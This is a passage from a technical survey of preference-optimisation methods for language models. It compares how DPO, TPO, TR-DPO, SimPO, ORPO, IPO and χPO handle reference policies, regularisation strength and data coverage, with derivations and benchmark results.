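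Razin and colleagues also reject the idea that the implicit reward does worse because the model must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They trained a model to distinguish Hamiltonian cycles (routes through a graph that visit every point exactly once) from other sequences of points. Its implicit reward was 99.3% accurate on new graphs, slightly better than the explicit reward model's 98.0%, but the model could not generate a single correct cycle. The implicit reward measures only how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference model, so good responses that start at one in $10^{20}$ can become 20,000 times more probable and still never appear in practice. High accuracy on a test set therefore doesn't show that the policy will produce good responses.

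### Training against shifted prompts and labels

Distributionally robust methods prepare for shifts by minimising the loss under the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. Two earlier variants of DPO, WDPO and KLDPO, apply this idea to the distribution of comparisons as a whole. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) instead treats three kinds of shift separately: changes in the mix of groups, in the prompts within each group, and in the labels.

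Their method, also called TPO, reweights groups much as Ramesh and colleagues do, but keeps the weights near the groups' original shares. It also makes small changes to the numerical representation of each prompt, choosing those that raise the loss most. For the labels, it allows up to a fraction $\rho$ to be wrong. If $m$ is the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, the loss for a pair becomes

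$$\log(1 + e^{-m}) + \rho \max(m, 0).$$

Unlike the ordinary DPO loss on a single label, this loss has its minimum at a finite gap when $\rho$ is between 0 and one half. That gap is $m = \log((1-\rho)/\rho)$, or about 2.9 when $\rho = 0.05$.

Jian and Yang simulated all three shifts with a dataset about emotions. They changed the proportions of six clusters of examples, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and altered the reward function used to generate the labels. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, TPO ranked 85.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 82.6% for DPO and 84.2% for WDPO. In the worst group, TPO ranked 79.9% correctly, DPO 76.4% and WDPO 78.8%. These are modest gains on a very small model, and ranking accuracy does not measure the quality of generated text. Replacing words with synonyms is also a much milder change than moving from Reddit posts to news articles.

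A separate experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, trained on responses that a reward model had labelled. TPO with $\rho = 0.005$ scored 79.6 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 75.4 for DPO. The two methods' scores on five other benchmarks differed by at most 1.2 points.

TPO doesn't address missing responses, because it keeps the recorded pairs fixed. Its loss still depends on the policy only through the gap between the two responses in each pair, so it doesn't determine the probability of $y_3$ in the example. The convergence theorem assumes a log-linear policy and coverage of the responses, meaning that the feature differences in the data cover every direction.

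### Checks before training

Developers can run some checks with a few hundred prompts from the dataset and several responses to each from the model they plan to train. If this model is also the reference policy, they can start by computing $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for both the dataset's responses and the model's own. Any particular long response is extremely improbable, so these values are useful mainly for comparing the two sets at similar lengths. If the model's own responses average −0.5 per token and the dataset's average −1.5, a 200-token response from the dataset is typically $e^{200}$ times less probable than one of the model's own. DPO would then learn mainly from text that the model almost never writes. An average can hide a few very improbable tokens, so developers can also check the lowest token log-probabilities separately.

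A high likelihood is less informative, because the model could have produced the data even if they don't represent the full range of its responses, as coverage requires. The three-response example would pass this check, since $y_1$ and $y_2$ together have 99.8% of the reference probability.

If the model $\mu$ that generated the dataset is available, developers can test whether the dataset covers the responses their own model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ tends to produce. They sample responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and average $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log \mu(y \mid x)$, which estimates $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \mu)$. This is more stable than averaging the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) / \mu(y \mid x)$, which a few rare responses can dominate.

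When $\mu$ is unknown, developers can estimate the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\mu$ by training a classifier to distinguish the model's own responses from an equal number of dataset responses. If the classifier gives a response a probability $s$ of coming from the model, then $s/(1-s)$ estimates the ratio. An $s$ of 0.5 means that the response is equally likely under both distributions, and an $s$ of 0.99 means that it is 99 times as likely under the model. The classifier may be relying on something trivial, such as a stock opening phrase, so developers should read the responses with $s$ closest to 0 or 1.

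The data should also contain good responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that if the comparisons include no high-reward responses, the DPO loss has no explicit gradient that raises the probability of such responses. Shared features may help, as they did for $y_3$, but only if the model generalises correctly. Developers can have the same judge compare the model's own responses with the dataset's preferred ones. If the model's responses often win, the dataset is a poor guide to improving the model, and labelling some of the model's own responses will probably help more than adding pairs from the old source.

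These checks describe the model before training, but the policy may later move to responses that the data don't cover. Developers can prepare for this by setting aside pairs from prompt sources they won't train on, labelled pairs of the model's own responses, and paraphrases of held-out responses. After a short trial run, they can compare the accuracy of the implicit reward on each set with that of an explicit reward model trained on the same data. If only the implicit reward does badly on the paraphrases, for example, it is probably relying too much on wording.

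## Choosing the reference policy

Once the labels and data are ready, the developer has to choose the frozen model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Most developers use a copy of the SFT model that they are about to train, as *RbtAct* (2026) does for a model that writes feedback on research papers. This choice settles three separate matters.

### Starting point, anchor and source

DPO training starts from the SFT model's parameters, and the implicit reward for a response depends on how far its probability has moved from its probability under the SFT model. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model also generates the responses in the dataset. A developer can use different models for these roles, starting from one, using another as the reference and training on text from several more.

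When other models wrote the responses being compared, the reference policy still works as a starting point and an anchor, because the developer can compute $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for any text. Only the assumption that the responses came from the reference policy fails. The guarantees of Song and colleagues depend on that assumption, so they no longer apply as stated.

Under ideal conditions, however, the source has no effect on the optimum. For one prompt, let $w(y_1,y_2)$ be the share of comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $p^*$ be the true probability that $y_1$ wins, and let $\hat p_\theta = \sigma(\hat r_\theta(y_1) - \hat r_\theta(y_2))$ be the policy's prediction. The expected DPO loss is

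$$-\sum_{\{y_1,y_2\}} w(y_1,y_2)\,\big[p^* \log \hat p_\theta + (1-p^*)\log(1-\hat p_\theta)\big].$$

The source of the responses affects only the weights $w$. Each bracket is optimal when $\hat p_\theta = p^*$, and $\pi^*$ satisfies this equality for every pair, so any positive weights lead to the same policy.

This argument assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, because otherwise no policy would fit every pair. It also assumes unlimited data, an unrestricted policy class, and a source and a reference that both give every response some probability. When any of these assumptions fails, the weights can change the result, as they did in the three-way cycle.

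### How the anchor changes the result

The reference policy matters even under ideal conditions. Suppose a prompt has two responses, and the second one's reward is higher by 1. The table gives the second response's probability at the exact optimum.

| Reference probabilities | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.86 |

All four policies correctly predict that the second response wins 73.1% of comparisons, and all four have the same expected loss, so a developer can't use the loss to tell which reference is better. The condition from Yang and colleagues implies that, starting from the uneven reference, the better response becomes more likely than the worse one only if $\beta$ is below $1/\log 9$, or about 0.46.

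For long responses, the reference policy's probabilities can differ by a much larger factor. If it makes the rejected response $e^{20}$ times as probable as the preferred one, a reward gap of 1 in favor of the preferred response reverses their order only when $\beta$ is below 0.05.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, observed this effect in a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. They trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from various language models with scores from GPT-4. Before DPO, the model gave the preferred response the higher probability in 43.5% of validation pairs. After DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, it did so in only 49.5%, although the implicit reward ranked 71.8% of pairs correctly. With $\beta = 0.01$, the policy ranked 60.5% of pairs correctly and the implicit reward 75.1%. Longer responses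 tend to have lower probabilities whatever their quality, so the policy's percentages partly reflect length.

Weakening the constraint toward the reference policy, by lowering $\beta$, also improved the model's responses, up to a point. Its length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 was 7.57 before DPO, 14.03 at $\beta = 0.1$, 16.25 at 0.01 and 12.36 at 0.005. A second model, Tulu 2 7B, peaked at $\beta = 0.02$ and produced degenerate text at 0.005.

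### Fine-tuning on the preferred responses first

When the responses in the preference dataset did not come from the reference policy, the usual fix, suggested by Rafailov and colleagues, is to fine-tune the model on the preferred responses and use the result as both starting point and reference. This makes text in the style of the dataset more probable under the reference, so DPO no longer trains on responses the model would almost never write.

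Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses helps with the rejected ones too. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF and found that the log probabilities of preferred and rejected responses rose together, presumably because both are dialogue in a similar style. Hong and colleagues regard this as a defect of supervised fine-tuning, since the model sometimes favoured the rejected response. For a reference policy it is partly a benefit, because both responses in a pair become closer to what the model would generate.

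But the fine-tuned model approximates the distribution of winners, not the source. Suppose that every comparison in the two-response example is between the first response and the second. The second wins 73.1% of them, however often the source wrote it, so fine-tuning to convergence gives a reference of (0.269, 0.731). DPO at $\beta = 1$ then raises the second response's probability to 0.881. DPO would need $\beta = 0.5$ to reach 0.881 from an even reference. The labels therefore move the policy twice, first through fine-tuning and then through DPO, and the KL penalty measures only the second move.

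Fine-tuning on the dataset's winners also adds no comparisons, so it provides no preference information about responses that nobody has judged. If the starting model already writes better responses than those winners, fine-tuning on them makes it worse before DPO begins. Labelling the reference policy's own responses instead satisfies the assumption that the preference data comes from the reference, at least at the start of training.

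### References that move during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference while DPO is running. They call the method trust-region DPO, or TR-DPO, after optimisation methods that limit each step to a region around the current point. A hard update copies the policy's parameters into the reference every $\tau$ steps. A soft update moves the reference part of the way after every step:

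$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

The DPO loss contains no KL penalty, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains the need for this by a KL penalty that grows until it dominates the loss. Instead, the weight of each pair in the gradient changes, falling from 0.5 to 0.047 once the implicit reward favours the preferred response by 3. The loss also becomes flatter, and Gorbatovski and colleagues conjecture that a policy that has begun to lower the probability of the dataset's responses then has trouble raising it again. A hard update resets every implicit reward to zero and every weight to 0.5.

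It also loosens the original constraint. Suppose that each round reaches its exact optimum for the same reward $r$ and that the developer then makes the result the new reference. After one round, $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$. After two, $\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} = \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}$. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_0\, e^{kr/\beta} = \pi_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta/k}\right),$$

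which is the optimum of a single round with $\beta/k$. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which resets the reference between stages of increasingly difficult comparisons, gives the general form: if the stages have different rewards, the exponent contains their sum.

Starting from the (0.9, 0.1) reference with $\beta = 1$, four rounds raise the second response's probability to 0.23, 0.45, 0.69 and then 0.86, the same as the table's entry for $\beta = 0.25$. Each round moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most 0.12 from that round's reference, but the final policy is 1.58 from the original. With enough rounds, the original reference only rules out responses to which it gives zero probability and has no other influence.

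Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge relaxing the constraint, and argue that this does no harm if quality improves. Their largest gains were with Llama 3 8B Base, where the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 18.2% for DPO and 27.7% for TR-DPO with a hard update every 32 steps. But they copied the DPO figure from Meng, Xia and Chen's *SimPO* (2024) instead of training their own baseline. Their SFT model scored 8.5% before preference training, compared with 6.2% for the one in *SimPO*, so some of the gain may come from a better starting point.

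The results were less consistent when GPT-4 directly compared Reddit summaries from Pythia models trained with the two methods. With an update every 512 steps, TR-DPO won 49.4% of comparisons and lost 41.0% at 6.9 billion parameters, but won 42.0% and lost 45.6% at 12 billion.

A separate test with Pythia 2.8B suggests refreshing does more than lower $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained models with DPO and TR-DPO at several values of $\beta$ and plotted GPT-4's quality ratings against the KL divergence from the original SFT model. At equally large divergences, TR-DPO's responses scored higher than DPO's. Exact optimisation would make the two methods equivalent, so the difference must come from the path training takes.

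Updating the reference too often can also hurt training. If the reference always equalled the current policy, every pair would keep a weight of 0.5, as in the unweighted baseline that made Rafailov and colleagues' model repeat one word. With Pythia 2.8B, TR-DPO improved as the interval between updates grew from 64 to 512 steps. But soft updates with $\alpha = 0.8$, which keep the reference very close to the policy, worked well for Llama 3, so the right frequency probably depends on the model and the length of training. TR-DPO uses the same fixed comparisons throughout, unlike methods that collect new samples in each round.

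### Anchoring to a different model

As $\beta$ grows, DPO's optimum approaches the reference, so a policy that starts from the reference hardly changes. If the reference is another model, such as a stronger one, a large $\beta$ instead trains the policy to copy that model's preferences between the two responses in each pair.

Liu and colleagues tried this with two stronger references. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores, with the best $\beta$ for each combination.

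| Reference | Reference's own score | Mistral 7B after DPO | Tulu 2 7B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 7.57 and 8.50 | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

"Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization" concludes that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model being trained. This explanation fits the results for Mistral, whose stronger reference came from the same base model. It explains the Tulu 2 results less well, because Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2 and doesn't share a tokenizer with Llama 3. The evidence also comes from only two starting models, which is too few to establish a rule.

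The trained Mistral model also did no better than its reference. It already scored 18.74 at $\beta = 10$, where DPO does little except train the model to copy the reference. Most of the gain therefore looks like distillation, which is useful only if the developer can't deploy the reference itself.

The most direct recent test, *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), separates the starting point from the reference policy without using an outside model. It trains the SFT model once with DPO, makes the result the reference, then returns to the original SFT model and trains it again on the same data. Length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates rose for both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B.

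| Model | DPO | Pre-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 24.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2% | 53.3% |

Extra training doesn't seem to be the cause. A second epoch of ordinary DPO, which takes as much computation, gave 11.0% and 35.2% for the two Llama models. A looser constraint doesn't explain much either. If both runs were solved exactly, the result would be the same as one run with $1/\beta = 1/\beta_1 + 1/\beta_2$. For the Qwen base model, which used 0.005 in the first run and 0.2 in the second, this lowers $\beta$ only to about 0.0049.

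Pan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the weights on the training pairs instead. With the trained reference, pairs that the first run learned well start with weights above the usual 0.5, and pairs that it still ranks wrongly start with weights below 0.5. This probably reduces the influence of mislabelled pairs, but it would also reduce the influence of correctly labelled pairs that are hard to learn.

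A developer can also use several references. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes a loss that is a weighted sum of the DPO losses for each reference, with weights that sum to one. Suppose two equally weighted references give the better of two responses probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy would give that response a probability of about 0.55. This would imply a win rate of 55% measured against the first reference and 92% against the second, when the true rate is 73%.

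In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the best $\beta$ was 1 with a suitable stronger reference and 0.01 or 0.02 with the starting model as the reference. Pan and colleagues also generally needed a larger $\beta$ for the second run. Comparing two references at the same $\beta$ can therefore lead to choosing the worse one.

### Losses without a reference

Deleting $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the DPO loss is equivalent to using a reference that gives every response the same probability. Liu and colleagues show that the corresponding objective rewards entropy, or randomness, instead of closeness to a model. At $\beta = 1$, the policy that maximizes this objective would produce mostly gibberish. A response with a reward 10 above nonsense would be only about 22,000 times as probable as any one nonsensical string, and there are nearly $10^{470}$ such strings of 100 tokens. A trained model stays fluent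 because training starts from a fluent model and the comparisons never push it towards nonsense.

When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with this loss alone, it scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its responses were twice as long. Practical methods therefore replace the reference policy with something else.

SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, uses the average log probability per token and a fixed margin $\gamma$:

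$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

DPO subtracts $\beta$ times the reference's log ratio for each pair, so the policy has to improve on a baseline that varies from pair to pair. SimPO uses the same margin for every pair. It also divides each response's log probability by its length, which replaces the reference's correction for length. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 200-token response has a log probability of −100 and a 100-token response has −50. The reference's log probabilities largely cancel this difference in DPO, and averaging removes it in SimPO.

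Removing either replacement makes SimPO perform worse. With Mistral 7B Base, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 16.8% without the margin, and to 11.9% without length normalisation, when the model began to write long, repetitive text. DPO's win rate was 15.1%. SimPO also beat DPO in the other three settings that Meng and colleagues tested, by 3.8 to 5.3 points. Pan and colleagues also found that SimPO beat DPO on their base models, but DPO was slightly ahead on the instruction-tuned ones, whose training pairs came from the models themselves and differed less in length.

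SimPO has no term that limits how far the policy moves. Meng and colleagues instead rely on a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of the starting model, and they found that the KL divergence on preferred responses was only moderate. They warn that the model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

ORPO, from Hong and colleagues, anchors to the preferred responses instead. Let $\bar p(y)$ be the exponential of the average log probability per token. ORPO minimises

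$$-\log \bar p(y_w) - \lambda \log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\bar p(y_w)}{1-\bar p(y_w)} - \log\frac{\bar p(y_l)}{1-\bar p(y_l)}\right).$$

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning and the second separates the preferred response from the rejected one, so one stage of training replaces two. Like the imitation term in advantage-weighted regression, the supervised term keeps the policy near the preferred responses in the data, regardless of what the starting model would have written. This suits a base model with no behavior worth preserving, but it is risky for a capable model when the preferred responses are mediocre.

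Hong and colleagues reported that Mistral 7B trained with ORPO scored 11.33% on AlpacaEval 2, slightly above the 10.99% of Zephyr-β, a DPO model trained from the same base with $\beta = 0.1$. Liu and colleagues' DPO model scored 16.25 with $\beta = 0.01$, while ORPO scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. Meng and colleagues started both methods from the same SFT models, tuned each one, and found DPO ahead in all four settings, by 0.4 to 11.8 points.

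## Choosing the loss and the strength of regularisation

After settling the labels, the data and the reference policy, a developer still has to choose $\beta$ and the loss. In DPO's derivation, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference, but it can have much less effect on a finite dataset.

### When β sets no limit

Take a pair of responses that no other comparison affects, and suppose that $y_1$ wins a share $p$ of the labels. The DPO loss is then lowest when the gap between the two log ratios is

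$$h(y_1,y_2) = \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With 90% agreement and $\beta = 0.1$, the gap is $10 \log 9$, or about 22. The odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$ are then $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, times their value under the reference. This is less extreme than it sounds for long responses, because a shift of 22 over 200 tokens averages 0.11 per token.

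If every label favours $y_1$, the optimal gap is infinite for any $\beta$. Ramesh and colleagues point out that the policy then overfits regardless of the KL factor. Unanimous labels are common in small samples. If people prefer $y_1$ 60% of the time, three independent labels agree 28% of the time. Most datasets have only one label for each pair, so the labels for those pairs are always unanimous.

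Training stops long before the gap becomes infinite. With one logit per response and plain gradient descent, the gap after many steps is roughly $\log(2\beta^2 t)/\beta$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. At $t = 10{,}000$ this gives 53 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 17 for $\beta = 0.5$. A larger $\beta$ still slows the gap's growth, but only stopping limits it. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) therefore treats early stopping as a form of regularisation, which under gradient descent limits how far the parameters move.

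A reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem, but clipping its scores also bounds the optimal gap in the second stage of RLHF.

### IPO's bounded target

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), their case for it is that DPO overfits and neglects the KL penalty when preferences are deterministic or nearly so. They start from a general objective:

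$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi(p(y \succ y'))\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If $\Psi$ is the log-odds function and Bradley-Terry holds, the first term is the average reward minus a constant, so this is the RLHF objective. Log-odds grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1. IPO uses $\Psi(p) = p$ instead, which can't exceed 1. The first term is then the policy's average Borda count $B(y)$. By the same algebra as for DPO, the optimum satisfies

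$$h(y_1,y_2) = \frac{B(y_1) - B(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The Borda counts are unknown, but the labels can replace them. Let $I$ be 1 if $y_1$ wins and 0 if it loses. When both responses are independent samples from $\mu$, the average of $h \cdot I$ equals the average of $h \cdot (B(y_1)-B(y_2))$, so a least-squares fit to $I/\beta$ has the same solution as a fit to the unknown difference. Each comparison counts in both orders. The target for $h(y_w,y_l)$ is $1/\beta$ and the target for $h(y_l,y_w)$ is 0, and since one is the negative of the other, the two squared errors combine into

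$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(h_\theta(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right]$$

times a constant, plus another constant. For an isolated pair, the best gap is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. The table compares it with DPO's at $\beta = 0.1$, in nats (units of natural logarithm).

| Share of labels for $y_1$ | DPO gap | IPO gap | Change in odds, DPO | Change in odds, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
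| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 | × 58 | × 2.7 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 | × 59,000 | × 12 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 | × 3.5 billion | × 55 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5.0 | Infinite | × 148 |

IPO therefore doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption. In the earlier three-way cycle, where the data contain ten times as many comparisons with B, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ gave A over 99% of the probability, while IPO gives it 73%. How often each response appears in the data still affects the result, but much less. If Bradley-Terry holds, IPO's optimum generally differs from RLHF's, because IPO's depends on win rates rather than rewards.

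IPO still makes DPO's other assumptions, including a suitable fixed reference and good coverage. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* notes that IPO keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities near its reference value, but doesn't keep each probability near its own reference value. Song and colleagues proved that IPO can therefore fail in the same way as DPO on responses missing from the data.

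Ramesh and colleagues show that minimising the IPO loss is ordinary linear regression when the policy's logits are linear in known features. The solution is finite and unique when the feature differences between paired responses span the feature space, even if all the labels are one-sided.

### χPO and the χ² penalty

To control responses missing from the data, a loss needs a penalty that reflects coverage. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this and propose χ²-preference optimisation, or χPO. It uses the χ² divergence,

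$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\Big)^2\right].$$

If the reference policy generated the data, the coverage coefficient is $C(\pi) = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$, so penalising the $\chi^2$ divergence directly penalises poor coverage. KL divergence averages only the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it can stay small even when coverage is poor. The policy in the earlier example, which gives 1% probability to a response that is 100,000 times less likely under the reference policy, has a KL divergence of about 0.1 but a coverage coefficient of about 1,000.

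Huang and colleagues keep the KL penalty and add the χ² penalty with the same weight $\beta$. If $z$ is the probability ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the combined divergence is the reference policy's average of $\tfrac12(z-1)^2 + z\log z$. At the optimum, its derivative with respect to $z$ must match the reward, up to a constant for each prompt:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\phi(z) + \text{constant}, \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

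The constant cancels between two responses, as it does in DPO. χPO therefore minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\text{clip}\big(\beta\phi(z_w) - \beta\phi(z_l)\big)\Big)\Big],$$

where clipping limits the difference to between $-2R_{\max}$ and $2R_{\max}$, and the true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Without clipping, the only change from DPO is the added $z$. The KL term is needed because a χ² penalty alone can make the optimal probability of a response exactly zero, and the policy then no longer determines the reward. Any positive weight on the KL term up to $\beta$ gives the same guarantee.

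The added $z$ reduces how far the optimal policy can move. At least one response has a ratio of 1 or less, and rewards differ by at most $R_{\max}$, so when $R_{\max}/\beta = 10$ the KL penalty allows ratios up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Huang and colleagues' bound for the mixed penalty is about 11, up to a constant, and solving $z + \log z = 11$ gives a ratio of 8.8.

One of their examples shows the benefit. A prompt has four responses, two of which, $a_1$ and $a_2$, are rare. The data consist of 100 comparisons between samples from the reference, and neither rare response appears in them, which has a probability of about 13%. The model class allows only two reward functions. One makes $a_1$ excellent and $a_2$ worthless, and the other does the reverse. The data can't distinguish the two functions, so training may choose the wrong one. The table shows the resulting policies at $\beta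 = 0.1$.

| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.402 | 0.934 |
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.596 | 0.029 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.003 | 0.037 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.255 | 0.201 | 0.467 |

Both policies come from the same mistaken reward. DPO does worse than the reference and puts most of its probability on a response that nobody judged, while χPO mostly gives the best response in the data. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 lifts DPO's average reward to 0.416, so much of the difference here depends on tuning. Using a two-prompt version, Huang and colleagues prove that no $\beta$ lets DPO match χPO as the dataset grows. DPO's error shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for χPO.

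### What χPO guarantees

Let $v(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward, with no penalty subtracted, and let $\varepsilon$ be the root mean square error of the learned reward differences over pairs from the reference. Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constants, the χPO policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$v(\pi') - v(\hat\pi) \lesssim \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi')} + \beta\, C(\pi') + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

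for every comparison policy $\pi'$ at once. The proof rests on the fact that a reward error of $\varepsilon$ under the reference can grow to at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$ under another policy. For the learned policy, the penalty offsets this error, because $\varepsilon\sqrt{C} - \beta C$ never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$, however large $C$ is. Only the coverage of $\pi'$ remains in the bound. This is the one-policy coverage guarantee that pessimistic methods in offline reinforcement learning aim for.

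The theorem requires Bradley-Terry preferences, responses sampled from the reference policy, a model class that contains the optimum of the mixed objective, and exact optimisation of the loss. It also assumes that implicit rewards for the same prompt never differ by more than some bound $V_{\max}$. The statistical error $\varepsilon$ is then at most of the order of

$$V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

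where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure.

If $R_{\max} = 3$, so that the best response beats the worst 95% of the time, the exponential factor multiplies the number of comparisons needed by $e^{12}$, or about 163,000. Huang and colleagues attribute the factor to the Bradley-Terry model itself, since earlier guarantees also contain it. When one response nearly always wins, the labels provide little information about the size of its advantage.

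χPO relies on a bound on implicit rewards, $V_{\max}$, to rule out policies that put too much probability on missing responses. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, a policy with probabilities (0.0714, 0.0286, 0.9) fits the one observed comparison exactly under the χPO loss, although 90% of its output is the missing response. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because it acts only on pairs in the dataset. The bound excludes the policy because, with χPO's link function, the missing response has an implicit reward about 458 higher than that of $y_1$, compared with about 8 under DPO. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing the bound may not always be practical, since it would mean checking every pair of responses. They also give a version of RLHF with a χ² penalty that avoids this assumption by using an explicit reward model with bounded scores.

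The $\beta$ that gives the best rate depends on how well the data cover the policy to be matched, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose $\beta$ from the data. Setting $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ avoids the need to know the coverage, but the loss then grows with $C(\pi')$ instead of its square root.

They also show that no such guarantee is possible for arbitrary preferences, including cyclic ones, when the goal is a policy that no other policy beats. In their counterexample, the data cover such a policy well, with no probability ratio above 2. But every algorithm fails on one of two problems, however many comparisons it has, because the data don't cover the rival policies needed to tell the problems apart. They propose an iterative version of χPO, based on self-play, which needs a stronger form of coverage.

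### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR with a Pythia model of about 1 billion parameters, training it with three seeds. They used GPT-4o to compare the trained model's summaries with those in the supervised fine-tuning dataset on 512 prompts.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
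| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the standard setting, $\beta = 0.05$ and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO tolerates a small $\beta$ or long training much better than DPO, but it doesn't produce a clearly better model than well-tuned DPO. Part of the difference in tolerance arises because the same $\beta$ imposes a stronger total penalty in χPO than in DPO.

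The exact link function could make training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used $z^\alpha + \gamma\log z$ in their experiments. For χPO they searched over $\alpha$ values of ¼ and 1 and $\gamma$ values of 0.1 and 1, while DPO has no corresponding parameters. Their table of settings lists 1.25 and 2 for $\alpha$, which are presumably the values of $1+\alpha$. If so, only the run with $\beta = 0.05$ and two epochs used the full ratio. The other five used its fourth root, for which they expect a guarantee with a slower rate. The theory also assumes that the comparisons come from the reference policy, but the TL;DR comparisons can't have, because they are older than Pythia.

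### A supervised term and its limits

A simpler approach is to add ordinary supervised fine-tuning to the DPO loss. Several groups derived this combination in 2024 from a pessimistic objective, which looks for the policy with the best value under the least favourable reward that still fits the labels:

$$\max_\pi \min_r\; \Big\{\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}.$$

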